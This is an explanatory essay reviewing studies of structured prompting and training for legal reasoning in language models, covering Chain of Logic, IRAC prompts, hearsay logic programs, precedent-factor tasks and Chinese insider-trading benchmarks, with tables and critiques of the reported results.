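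One of the tasks concerns personal jurisdiction, the power of a state's courts over a particular defendant. Under LegalBench's simplified rule, a court has this power if the defendant is domiciled in the state, which roughly means having a permanent home there, or if the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arises from those contacts.

In one question, Ana buys a bike from David's shop in Louisiana and rides it home to Texas, where the seat explodes. She sues him in Louisiana. Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, answered that the court had jurisdiction and gave David's domicile in Louisiana as its first reason. The facts do not include where David lives. The shop and the sale support the same conclusion without that claim, so a grader who checked only the outcome would not notice the invented fact.

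### Six steps from the rule to the verdict

*Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) presents a template that makes a model write out the logic of a rule before it reaches a verdict. In its example, the question is whether an Oregon court has personal jurisdiction over Dustin, who lives in Arizona and repairs computers in California, Oregon and Washington. On his way to a job in Washington, he has a car crash in Oregon with Laura, who is from Texas, and she sues him in Oregon.

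1. *Label the inputs.* The prompt presents the rule, the facts and the issue under separate headings.
2. *Split the rule.* The model finds three elements. A is that the defendant is domiciled in the state, B is that he has sufficient contacts with it, and C is that the claim arises from those contacts.
3. *Write the logic.* The model combines the elements as A or (B and C).
4. *Answer each element.* A is false, because Dustin lives in Arizona. B is true, because he repairs computers in Oregon. C is true, because the crash happened in Oregon.
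5. *Put the answers into the expression.* It becomes false or (true and true).
6. *Resolve it.* The result is true, so the court has jurisdiction.

The model writes all this in a single response. Its prompt contains one complete worked example for a different rule, so the model has to work out the new rule's elements and logic itself.

With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-3.5 reached the opposite result. Its answer was that Dustin had contacts with Oregon, but that a car accident had nothing to do with his computer repair business. This reads like something a defence lawyer might write, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. The answer also gives the verdict before any reasoning.

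The example offers only limited support for Chain of Logic. Both answers treat B as true and differ only on C. If C were false, the expression would be false or (true and false), and the chain-of-thought verdict would be right. The correction therefore came from GPT-3.5's different answer to C, not from the explicit logic. Its reasoning for that answer was weak. The crash happened in Oregon, but B relied on Dustin's repair work there, and the model never connected the two. The missing step is that driving through the state on business is itself a contact with it.

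Another example from Servantez and colleagues shows more clearly what the logic adds. They gave GPT-4 a "self-ask" prompt, which has the model pose and answer its own intermediate questions. GPT-4 correctly found that the defendant was domiciled in the state. Domicile (A) is enough by itself to satisfy the rule, but GPT-4 still reached the wrong verdict. Writing out "true or (B and C)" first would have made that mistake much harder to make.

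### Large gains for one model and small gains for the others

Servantez and colleagues tested the template on eight LegalBench tasks that use three rules. One task has 50 questions on personal jurisdiction. Six have 300 questions each on diversity jurisdiction, which lets US federal courts hear certain disputes between citizens of different states. The last is to identify which of 54 loan clauses are "J.Crew blockers", provisions that restrict a borrower's transfers of intellectual property to its subsidiaries. The four models tested were current in early 2024 and are now far behind the best ones.

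The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, with equal weight for each of the three rules.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 76.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 60.8 | 75.4 |
| One-line IRAC | 57.2 | 90.6 | 65.3 | 62.8 | 69.0 |
| Syllogism | 75.5 | 90.1 | 58.4 | 52.2 | 69.1 |
| Worked example, answer only | 72.6 | 88.6 | 65.1 | 45.5 | 68.0 |
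| Chain of thought with example | 70.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 46.4 | 69.4 |
| Self-ask with example | 68.2 | 86.3 | 67.5 | 46.5 | 67.1 |
| Chain of Logic with example | 87.0 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

Chain of Logic scored highest with every model and was the only prompt that beat the plain one on average. But most of that average gain came from GPT-3.5, which improved by 10.7 points. GPT-4 gained 1.9 points, Mistral 2.3 and Llama 0.4. GPT-4 was already above 90%, so it had less room to improve. Prompt comparisons from 2026 test whether stronger models gain anything.

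The plain prompt had no worked example, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. This probably matters little for GPT-3.5, because the other prompts with an example all scored below the plain one. On the diversity questions, however, GPT-4 could get nearly all the benefit of Chain of Logic from a much simpler prompt. It scored 87.1% with the plain prompt, 93.6% after seeing one solved question with only its answer, 94.2% with the syllogism prompt, which has no example, and 94.3% with Chain of Logic.

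GPT-3.5's biggest gains came on diversity jurisdiction questions that require addition. The rule requires that no plaintiff and defendant come from the same state and that the amount in dispute exceed $75,000. In a sample question from the hardest task, two people sue a man for $42,000 over a trademark and $71,000 over a copyright. Neither claim is large enough alone, but together they total $113,000. On one task that required this kind of addition, Chain of Logic beat the plain prompt by 36 points, perhaps because treating the amount as a separate element let the model work through the arithmetic. On the hardest task, GPT-3.5 with Chain of Logic still got only 61.7% right.

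The template also made GPT-4 worse at recognising J.Crew blockers. Its score fell from 100% to 92.6%, a loss of four of the 54 clauses. The cause may be the wording of the rule in the prompt. Under that rule, a blocker "typically includes" a ban on certain transfers *and* a requirement for the lenders' consent, while Servantez and colleagues describe the task as if either one were enough. A model that turned the text into "A and B" would reject a clause that contained only the ban. With a plain prompt, the model can read the rule more loosely. This is only a guess because the difference is so small, but many real statutes use "and" and "or" just as carelessly.

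### Why naming the stages did less

The one-line IRAC prompt lowered GPT-3.5's average by 19 points, and the model's score on J.Crew blockers fell from 87.0% to 42.6%. The prompt made almost no difference to GPT-4. It probably works poorly because LegalBench questions already contain the issue and the rule, so the first two stages of IRAC only repeat the question. All the difficulty is in the third stage, where the prompt's only guidance is the word "application". Chain of Logic devotes four of its six steps to that stage.

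The syllogism prompt has a similar gap because it treats the whole rule as one major premise. A model can quote the rule correctly without identifying its three conditions. Servantez and colleagues also found this kind of omission in GPT-4's self-ask answers, which generated questions about only two of the three elements of personal jurisdiction.

In an ablation with GPT-3.5 that removed one step of Chain of Logic at a time, accuracy dropped by 12.9 points without the step that splits the rule into elements and by 14.8 without the logical expression. This supports the idea that the explicit logic matters. But removing the labels from the rule, facts and issue lowered accuracy even more, by 25.9 points, so some of the template's benefit came from laying out the question more clearly.

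Removing the separate questions about each element lowered GPT-3.5's score by 49.3 points, to far below its score with a plain prompt. A template with a missing step was evidently worse than no template, so each drop may partly measure the confusion caused by an incomplete worked example. The exact numbers also need caution. Servantez and colleagues attribute them to the personal jurisdiction task, but that task has 50 questions, so each answer is worth 2 points and a drop of 25.9 is impossible. Most of the figures would fit the 54 J.Crew clauses.

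All these scores come from final answers. Nobody counted how often Chain of Logic reached the right verdict through a wrong element, or tested whether removing a step brought back the errors that step should prevent. The format would make such a count fairly easy, because each element has its own question, reason and answer. A grader could have flagged the thin reason for C in Dustin's case without rejecting the rest.

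### IRAC headings at SemEval 2024

On another set of questions, naming the stages seemed to help. These questions, about US civil procedure, came from a 2024 task in SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language software. Each item includes some background law, a question and a proposed answer, which the model has to accept or reject. Lu and Kao (2024), in *0x.Yuan at SemEval-2024 Task 5*, compared four legal schemes on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. Their prompts describe each stage in a sentence and tell the model to write that stage between labelled tags.

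| Prompt | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.49 | 55% |
| Chain of thought | 0.53 | 58% |
| TREACC | 0.59 | 62% |
| IRAC | 0.60 | 63% |
| IRAAC (adds an alternative analysis) | 0.60 | 63% |
| MIRAC (adds material facts and arguments) | 0.60 | 63% |

The legal schemes scored about 10 F1 points higher than a direct answer and 6 or 7 higher than chain of thought. Their headings may not explain the whole gain, since Mixtral wrote its analysis in response to one prompt and made its decision in response to a second that included the analysis. Chain of thought might also have improved with a similar second prompt.

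About 99% of the analyses followed the required structure, but even with the best schemes, only 63% of the verdicts were right. Extra headings made no difference to the scores. Lu and Kao found that IRAC, IRAAC and MIRAC produced very similar analyses, so adding a heading for an alternative view apparently did not lead the model to produce one. The IRAC analysis they print does not answer where the plaintiff can sue. Its "conclusion" is that ambiguities about residency make this complicated to decide.

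Their main example, drawn from a famous dispute between two Kentucky taxi companies, has a more serious problem. Before the Supreme Court's *Erie* decision of 1938, a federal court could apply general federal common law to such a case, even where Kentucky's courts took a different view. The dataset marks the proposed answer, that the court should apply Kentucky law, as false. With the IRAC prompt, Mixtral's output correctly rejected that answer but then contradicted the rejection, reasoning that *Erie* requires federal courts to follow state law and so the court would apply Kentucky law.

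That argument supports the proposal the model had just rejected. Lu and Kao still call the IRAC answer the most legally sound of the three they compare. In the terms used for Mara's case, the verdict is correct but the analysis is unsound, and the answer counts as fully correct in the F1 score.

### Leaving the logic to a program

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, went further than Chain of Logic by not having the model perform the last step. They used LegalBench's questions about hearsay, an out-of-court statement that someone introduces to prove that what it asserts is true. US courts generally exclude such evidence. In one question, a police officer asks Martin whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. Is the nod hearsay if the issue is whether Martin threw the punch?

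The model first picks out the disputed issue $l$ (whether Martin punched James), the statement $s$ (the smile and nod) and the assertion $a$ (that he did punch him). In a second step, it decides which properties each of these has. A logic program then applies the rule:

$$H(s,l)\leftrightarrow S(s)\land O(s)\land\exists a\,[A(s,a)\land I(s,l)\land P(s,l)]$$

The left side, $H(s,l)$, means that $s$ is hearsay on issue $l$. This holds exactly when $s$ is a statement ($S$), someone made it out of court ($O$), and it contains an assertion $a$ ($A$) that a party introduces on that issue ($I$) to prove that the assertion is true ($P$). Martin's nod meets every condition, because a nod in reply to a question counts as a statement. The model can't combine the conditions wrongly, though it can still misjudge whether one is met.

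The full version of the template also pairs properties with their opposites, such as "in court" and "out of court". Without the pairs, o1 tended to find hearsay where there was none. Its precision rose from 0.679 to 0.907 when it had to choose between the paired properties.

Sadowski and Chudziak tested six models on about 95 questions. The table compares the full template's F1 score with those of two simpler prompts. The few-shot prompt contains only solved questions, while the chain-of-thought prompt adds reasoning steps.

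| Model | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.714 | 0.767 | 0.929 |
| o3-mini | 0.740 | 0.658 | 0.80 (published as 0.867) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.699 | 0.722 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.734 | 0.694 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.744 | 0.704 | 0.697 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | 0.805 | 0.701 |

Sadowski and Chudziak summarise the gains for o1 and o3-mini, the two OpenAI reasoning models in the test, as 12 to 14 points, but these figures use different baselines. The 14.5 points for o1 measure the effect of adding the paired properties to the template, and its gain over the few-shot prompt was 21.5 points. For o3-mini, the published gain over the few-shot prompt is 12.7 points, but its F1 score doesn't match its precision and recall. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so a precision of 0.821 and a recall of 0.780 give an F1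 of 0.80 and a real gain of about 6 points.

The result for o1 is still impressive. o1 made about 20 mistakes with the few-shot prompt and 6 with the full template, a difference too large to be due to chance. For o3-mini, the improvement was about three more correct answers.

The other four models all scored lower with the full template than with the few-shot prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught every case of hearsay, but nearly half the items it called hearsay were not. Sadowski and Chudziak suggest that the long list of properties overloaded some models. The definitions may also have been poor, since computer scientists wrote them without legal experts. However, steps written by experts also lowered scores in a test on insider-trading cases.

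To see how much the logic program contributed, they gave the models the same definitions in a single prompt without it. o1's F1 score was then 0.835, 9 points below the full template and 12 above the few-shot prompt, so more than half of its total gain came without the program. The other 9 points could come from the program or from working in separate prompts, because the single-prompt version removed both. This method also differs from Chain of Logic in supplying the definitions, since in Chain of Logic the model has to find the elements itself. Anyone using this method on section 12 would first have to write out the section's elements by hand.

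### Comparing precedents one factor at a time

Both methods work on rules with a fixed list of conditions. Lawyers in common-law countries also argue from precedent, and a template can split that task into steps too. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on trade-secret cases. Their prompts state a goal, define every term, list the steps, show a worked example and specify the form of the answer.

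The prompts describe each case as a set of factors, which are standard facts that each favour one side. In an example from the paper, Company A sues a former employee for stealing its secrets. The employee knew the information was confidential, but Company A had no security measures and had waived its confidentiality agreement. In an earlier case, Company B lost a similar lawsuit because it had no security measures. Company A wants to show that its case is different from Company B's.

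The test has three tasks of increasing difficulty:

- *Task 1* is to list the distinctions, the differences that make the precedent a poor guide. The employee's knowledge is one, because it helps Company A and Company B had nothing like it. The waiver is a difference too, but it makes Company A's position even worse, so it doesn't count.
- *Task 2* is to analyse one distinction using a diagram that links factors to broader legal concerns. A lawyer can emphasise the employee's knowledge if the precedent had nothing else to show that the defendant knew of the confidentiality. An opponent can downplay it if something else in the precedent served the same purpose.
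- *Task 3* is to find every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and an opponent can't downplay. The answer is correct only if the whole list is right.

A program generated 253 problems for each task and worked out the correct answers from the definitions. All six models got every problem in Task 1 right. The table shows their accuracy on the other tasks and the average number of reasoning tokens for right and wrong answers.

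| Model | Task 2 accuracy | Task 2 tokens, right / wrong | Task 3 accuracy | Task 3 tokens, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 3,081 / 4,456 | 23.3% | 6,126 / 7,355 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8% | 2,977 / 2,951 | 21.7% | 7,371 / 6,896 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning) | 78.7% | 9,246 / 10,872 | 34.0% | 15,393 / 16,134 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.1% | 1,568 / 1,865 | 22.5% | 3,607 / 4,077 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.8% | 5,088 / 5,250 | 11.5% | 15,263 / 15,290 |
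| Qwen3 (no reasoning) | 30.0% | – | 0.0% | – |

Compounding errors explain some of the collapse in Task 3. The problem that Zhang and colleagues analyse in detail has four distinctions. A model that judged each one correctly 78.7% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right about 38% of the time. Qwen3's 34.0% is close to that. On the same assumption, GPT-5 would have scored about 72%, but it scored only 23.3%. The number of distinctions may vary between problems, and Task 3 problems may be harder in other ways, but GPT-5 seems to have trouble applying the steps repeatedly and keeping track of the results.

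A detailed template was not enough for reliable answers, even though the prompts included all the definitions and steps the models needed. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the template with a plain prompt, so it might still have helped a great deal. The test also does not show how well the models would do with ordinary case reports, where they would have to find the factors themselves.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models consistently spend more effort on answers they get wrong. GPT-5's wrong answers in Task 2 used 45% more tokens than its right ones. But in their figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote slightly less in both tasks when it was wrong, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no difference in Task 3.

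A long chain of thought may therefore signal a mistake, but it probably doesn't cause it. Difficult problems take longer and also produce more errors. Reasoning at length seems to help overall, since the version of Qwen3 trained to do it scored 78.7% on Task 2 and the other version scored 30.0%.

A model can miss a relevant factor when its chain of thought is shorter. On one Task 3 problem, Qwen3 repeated the definitions several times and checked each distinction against them, and its analysis was more accurate than gpt-oss-120b's. gpt-oss-120b moved quickly through the same steps and classified one distinction as significant because it found nothing in the precedent that served the same purpose, although the precedent contained such a factor two links away in the diagram.

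## Expert-written steps against the model's own plan in insider-trading cases

Chain of Logic and the precedent prompts gave models a worked example or a set of definitions as well as an order of steps. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler template that gives only the order. They used Chinese cases of insider trading, which means trading shares using important information that is not yet public, and compared steps written by legal experts with the model's own plan. The expert steps raised most models' scores, but two of the strongest reasoning models lost about a third of their marks for coherence.

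### Three prompts, one instruction apart

The cases come from MSLR, a dataset of 1,389 documents that China's securities regulator, top court and top prosecutor issued between 2005 and 2024. A legal team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University broke each document into about 43 fields, such as the date the inside information arose, how the trader learned of it, the illegal profit and the articles of law applied. Graduate students annotated more than 900 cases by hand. DeepSeek-V3 then extracted fields on a larger scale, and legal experts reviewed each item.

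All three prompts begin in the same way. They tell the model that it is an experienced lawyer who knows the rules on insider trading, and ask it to analyse the case under the relevant statutes and evidence, decide who is liable and set out its full reasoning. The standard prompt adds only the facts of the case. The other two also contain a short instruction:

- *Expert steps:* analyse in turn how the inside information arose, when the person became aware of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the law that applies and the penalty.
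- *Own plan:* work out the most logical order of analysis for this case, then follow it strictly.

This comparison is cleaner than the Yunnan one because only the plan changes. No prompt includes the text of the law. The standard prompt already asks for a complete chain of reasoning, so any gain from the expert steps is in addition to the effect of that request.

The team derived its steps from IRAC, but the order is different. The applicable law comes fifth, after the model has decided whether the information counted as inside information. That decision is partly legal, and under IRAC the model would state the rule first.

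### Coverage and apparent coherence

Yu, Lin and colleagues scored the answers in two ways. *IRAC Recall* is the average share of the experts' fields that an answer matches:

$$\text{IRAC Recall}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i}{R_i}$$

$N$ is the number of cases, $R_i$ is the number of fields in the experts' trace for case $i$, and $O_i$ is the number that the model's answer matches. For the other score, a model judge grades each answer A, B or C. An A is for complete and rigorous reasoning, a B for generally reasonable reasoning with gaps, and a C for disorganised or legally wrong reasoning. With $N_A$, $N_B$ and $N_C$ as the numbers of each grade, the score is:

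$$\text{Judge score}=\frac{N_A+N_B/2}{N_A+N_B+N_C}$$

Suppose Chen, a company secretary, learns on 3 March that a rival will buy her company. She buys shares on 5 March, the company announces the deal on 20 March, and she makes 80,000 yuan. The experts' trace has five fields: the three dates, the profit and the article of law. A model that gets everything except the article matches four of the five fields, or 0.8. If it matches three of six fields in another case, its average recall over the two cases is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2, or 65%. If the judge gives these answers an A and a B, the judge score is (1 + 0.5) / 2, or 75%.

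Recall measures how much of the experts' trace an answer covers. It doesn't penalise false additions, so the answer about Chen could include an invented confession and still score 0.8. An answer that listed all five items without connecting them would score 1. The 25 fields the team sorted for matching include the person's name, gender and year of birth, which have little to do with legal reasoning.

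Dates and amounts must match exactly. For descriptions and legal provisions, software compares the meaning of the two texts and counts them as a match if their similarity is at least 0.6 out of 1. That threshold allows for different wording, but it may also accept a wrong citation, because "Article 53 of the Securities Law" and "Article 73 of the Securities Law" differ by only one digit.

The score measures how coherent the judge, another model, rates the reasoning. The judge is also given the official reasoning and decision, which should help it detect legal errors. But its instructions list the same six steps as the expert prompt, and an answer must cover all six to earn an A. A model given the expert prompt therefore has the list of steps it will be graded on. A higher grade could mean that the model reasoned better, or only that it wrote something for each step.

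*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, by Lee, On and colleagues, presents a dataset that stays closer to the legal dispute. They turn each court judgment into a tree of the parties' arguments and the court's conclusions, and check whether a model's reasoning covers those issues and gets them right. Under such a rubric, a model would get no credit for stating Chen's year of birth unless someone had argued about it in the case.

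### Most models gained and some lost heavily

The team tested 19 models, including four that developers had trained further on legal texts. Each cell below gives the score with the standard prompt, then the score with the expert steps. "Distill" marks smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Type | IRAC Recall (%) | Judge score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Chinese | General | 46.8 → 53.9 | 29.6 → 60.4 |
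| GLM4-9B | General | 50.8 → 57.0 | 52.4 → 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 56.8 → 57.7 | 65.7 → 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General | 61.3 → 58.1 | 68.5 → 57.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 53.5 → 58.9 | 58.1 → 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 65.7 → 62.3 | 80.0 → 68.1 |
| GPT-4 | General | 64.0 → 66.5 | 61.1 → 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | General | 66.1 → 71.8 | 68.5 → 89.0 |
| AIE-51-8-law | Legal | 39.4 → 39.7 | 14.9 → 21.7 |
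| Cleverlaw | Legal | 41.9 → 43.5 | 40.2 → 43.6 |
| Law-Justice | Legal | 39.8 → 41.1 | 32.1 → 42.7 |
| Lawyer-LLM | Legal | 45.9 → 52.6 | 27.7 → 65.2 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reasoning | 43.4 → 44.2 | 35.8 → 44.3 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 47.7 → 48.9 | 58.1 → 40.9 |
| Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 51.7 → 50.1 | 73.5 → 53.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 65.7 → 55.5 | 93.7 → 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 65.8 → 58.6 | 94.8 → 62.7 |
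| o1-mini | Reasoning | 72.5 → 70.1 | 69.7 → 55.5 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 63.6 → 67.4 | 82.9 → 84.5 |

With the expert steps, recall rose for 13 of the 19 models and the judge's score rose for 11. GPT-4o improved on both measures and had the highest judge score of any model using the steps, 89.0. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 fell from the top of the judge's ranking to below GLM4-9B, a far smaller model than R1.

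Recall rose and the judge score fell for two models. Qwen2.5-7B barely changed, gaining 0.9 points of recall and losing 0.3 in judge score. Distill-Qwen-7B covered slightly more of the experts' fields, gaining 1.2 points of recall, but the judge rated its answers much lower, by 17.3 points.

Even where both measures rose, they often rose by very different amounts. Lawyer-LLM gained 37.5 points in judge score but only 6.7 in recall. Part of the difference comes from the scales. A missing stage can turn an A into a B, which lowers the grade by half a mark, while one missing field out of 25 lowers recall by 0.04. A reminder to discuss illegal gains could therefore raise the grade a lot and the recall very little. Even with the expert steps, Lawyer-LLM's answers missed nearly half of the experts' fields, so the judge's score alone would give an exaggerated impression of its improvement.

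### The case of the deputy director

Yu, Lin and colleagues attribute the losses to the imposed sequence of steps interfering with a reasoning model's own way of working through a case. They think this leads the model to misapply the law and make up parts of the analysis. They base this explanation on case analyses by legal experts and print one example in full.

The case concerns Qu, deputy office director at a Shenzhen company. In December 2007 he reviewed a draft approval for a cooperation plan involving two of another company's factory buildings. Four days later, and a week before the plan became public, he bought 83,700 of the other company's shares. DeepSeek-R1 found him liable for insider trading with both the standard prompt and the prompt containing expert steps. The judge gave the standard answer an A and the answer with expert steps a C, and the legal experts agreed.

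The answers differ mainly in which version of the Securities Law they cite. The standard answer cites the 2005 version, which applied to conduct in 2007. The other answer cites the 2019 version, which did not exist when Qu bought the shares. Its verdict is correct but its analysis is unsound, and a reader who didn't check the statute's date might not notice.

The expert steps also produced some headings with little under them. The standard answer didn't calculate Qu's illegal gains. The answer that followed the expert steps has a section on them, but the section gives no amount, only a formula with the purchase price "to be confirmed". Under mitigating circumstances, it lists questions such as whether Qu had confessed. The prompt made the model raise both points, as a template should, but the model didn't analyze either one.

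The published comparison is wrong that the answer with expert steps leaves out the early stage of the inside information, because the printed answer gives 27 March 2007 as the date when the information first formed. Its criticism that the answer uses the wrong version of the statute is sound, but one case can't establish why the model chose that version. R1 had to rely on memory for the law with both prompts, and the standard prompt might have led to the same mistake on another run.

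### Does an imposed plan interfere with reasoning?

If expert-written steps interfere with a model's own plan, they should hurt reasoning models and not affect the others. The results fit this prediction only loosely. Judge scores fell for five of the seven reasoning models and three of the other twelve. But two reasoning models, o3-mini and Distill-Qwen-1.5B, improved on both measures, and two of the other models, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3, did worse on both.

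A model's starting score predicts the result at least as well. The eight models with the lowest judge scores under the standard prompt all scored higher with the expert steps, while eight of the other eleven scored lower. Perhaps the steps help models that tend to leave things out and hinder the others. Models near the top of the scale also have more room to fall than to rise.

The results also differ by developer. Nine of the models come from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, counting AIE-51-8-law, which other developers adapted from Qwen. Seven of those nine received lower judge scores with the expert-written steps, compared with only one of the other ten. The judge was also a DeepSeek model, so its scores may have favored the way these models write without a supplied plan. That can't be the whole explanation, because recall, which doesn't depend on how the judge scores writing style,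 also fell by 10 points for QwQ and 7 for R1.

A study of Brazilian bar exam questions suggests that strong models can handle a structure written by someone else. In *Monotonic Scaffolding as a Diagnostic Lens for Legal Reasoning in LLMs*, Calais, Santos and colleagues divided expert explanations of 3,123 questions into facts, issue, rules, application and conclusion. They gave 17 models the question alone, then added one part at a time, with an extra stage that only named the relevant law. No model got steadily worse as the guidance grew. At all four of its reasoning settings, GPT-5.2 usually answered correctly from the start and stayed correct.

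Some smaller models switched from correct to incorrect answers after receiving additional correct guidance. This still happened when Calais and colleagues took the majority answer from three runs, so random variation between runs doesn't fully explain it. Gemma-3-4B chose the right option only 82% of the time even when the prompt included the conclusion. These problems occurred in the weaker models, whereas in MSLR the weakest models improved.

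The Brazilian prompts supplied the content of each stage, whereas the MSLR steps prescribe what the model writes and in what order. A model can use a correct rule without changing how it reasons. The two results are compatible if the problem comes from having to fill a fixed sequence from memory, but they count against the broader idea that any outside structure disturbs a strong reasoning model.

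### What the model's own plan adds

According to Yu, Lin and colleagues, models did better with their own plans than with the expert steps. They show this in a chart without giving the scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Some models' scores with the expert steps are also easy to beat. If QwQ scored 70 with its own plan, for example, it would beat its score with the expert steps by 10 points but still be almost 24 points below its score with the standard prompt. A lawyer deciding whether to ask for a plan at all needs the comparison with the standard prompt.

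Legal experts sorted the plans generated by three well-known models and found that they consistently included seven core legal elements, though in varying forms. An expert-written sequence of steps may therefore add few topics that such models would otherwise miss.

The team suggests that a model free to choose its own steps can find another approach when the first is blocked, and compares this to the "Hydra effect", in which some parts of a network compensate when researchers disable others. The experiment did not test this idea. A simpler explanation is that the model fits its plan to the case, while the expert steps are the same for every document. A plan for Qu's case, for example, could have skipped calculating his gains because the facts gave no prices.

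We could separate the two explanations by giving each model another model's plan for the same case. If that plan worked as well as the model's own, the benefit would come from fitting the plan to the case. If it did as badly as the expert steps, interference would be a much more plausible explanation.

### How far to trust the scores

The large changes in judge score, such as QwQ's loss of 34 points and GPT-4o's gain of 21, are probably not due to chance. If each average covers all 1,389 cases, random variation between cases would account for a difference of at most about 4 points. Small changes, such as o3-mini's gain of 1.7, could be noise.

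The team ran each model only once per case and prompt. This has little effect on the averages, because random differences between runs mostly cancel out over so many cases, but it means the experiment can't measure consistency. A template might make a model's answers more stable from run to run without raising its average, which would still be useful to a law firm.

The choice of judge is a more serious concern. The judge was DeepSeek-R1 according to the main text and DeepSeek-V3 according to an appendix, and both were also among the models tested. The judge gave its highest score, 94.8, to R1's answers to the standard prompt, although GPT-4o and o1-mini had better recall with the same prompt. The judge also saw each model's three answers together, labeled by prompt, so the labels could have influenced its scores.

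However, legal experts graded 380 randomly chosen answers, 20 from each model, and agreed with R1's grade 87.96% of the time. If every disagreement were by one grade and in the same direction, a score would shift by about 6 points. Errors of that size in both prompts' scores could change the difference between them by up to about 12 points, which is still much less than QwQ's loss. But the agreement rate is an average over 19 models, and 20 answers per model are too few to show whether R1's grades were especially inflated for one of them. Model judges also have general weaknesses, such as favoring polished text.

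All the cases concern insider trading, which suits a fixed sequence unusually well because the same few facts matter in nearly every case. A contract dispute may depend on one unusual clause that a six-step list could easily miss. The team also tested only one expert sequence, and a sequence that began with the law might have produced better results.

### Training the structure into the model

If an imposed plan conflicts with a model's habits, developers can try to change the habits. They usually have a stronger model write structured analyses and train a smaller one to imitate them. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) uses two versions of each bar exam explanation, the original text and the same explanation in IRAC form. Because the legal content is the same, training on each version separately can show what the structure adds.

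*Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, credits its 10-point gain on bar exam questions to IRAC itself rather than to chain of thought in general. Putting the correct legal passage in the prompt raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.5%, and the paper concludes that finding the right law appears to be the main bottleneck. From those two figures alone, that conclusion seems doubtful, because the right passage added only 3.4 points and the model still got nearly four in ten questions wrong.

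Training can also reward reasoning that is structured but empty. *LegalΔ* (2025) tries to prevent this by having the model answer both directly and after reasoning, and rewarding it for the information that the reasoning adds. A paragraph that only repeats the question should then receive very little reward.

In August 2026, Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, published a method called Juris Policy Optimization. It trains small models to predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases in four steps: facts, statute, charge and sentence. A larger model, which knew the correct outcomes, first wrote four-step explanations for the small model to imitate. This resembles the student habit of starting from the conclusion and making the analysis fit, and the team accepts that the explanations may be after-the-fact justifications. The small model then practised with this reward:

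$$R=0.75\,R_{legal}+0.0625\,R_{structure}+0.1875\,R_{consistency}$$

Most of the reward is for a correct outcome in the required format. The consistency part uses statistics from past cases to check whether the facts make the cited articles likely, whether the articles fit the charge, and whether the sentence is typical for it. The structure part is:

$$R_{structure}=\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}(G_k)\,\min\big(\log(1+\eta\,\ell_k),\,1\big)$$

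$\mathbb{I}(G_k)$ is 1 if step $k$ appears in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. $\ell_k$ is the step's length divided by a target minimum, and $w_k$ and $\eta$ are constants. The reward for a step therefore rises with its length, up to a limit, regardless of its content, so training on this reward alone would teach a model to fill in headings.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B performed on recent criminal cases. The scores for articles and charges are F1 scores. The sentence score is 1 for an exact prediction and about 0.74 for one that is 10% off.

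| Version | Articles | Charge | Sentence | All four steps present | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.451 | 0.382 | 0.114 | 0.284 | 0.198 |
| After imitation | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 | 0.895 | 0.622 |
| Full method | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 | 0.967 | 0.791 |
| Without structure reward | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.755 |
| Without consistency reward | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.958 | 0.682 |

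Imitation brought the biggest improvement, but it also exposed the model to about 240,000 solved cases. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same cases without the four steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the structure. In the ablations, removing the structure reward lowered the share of complete answers by 10.6 points but the scores for articles and charges by little more than 1 point each, so that reward mainly improved structure. Removing the consistency reward affected the outcome more, lowering the sentencing score by 5.5 points.

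A large model may not need this training. Without it, DeepSeek-V3.2 included all four steps in 95.8% of its answers and scored 0.924 on articles, almost the same as the trained small model. Kang, Liu and colleagues warn that their measures of completeness and consistency reflect what they trained for, and they treat the outcomes as the main evidence.

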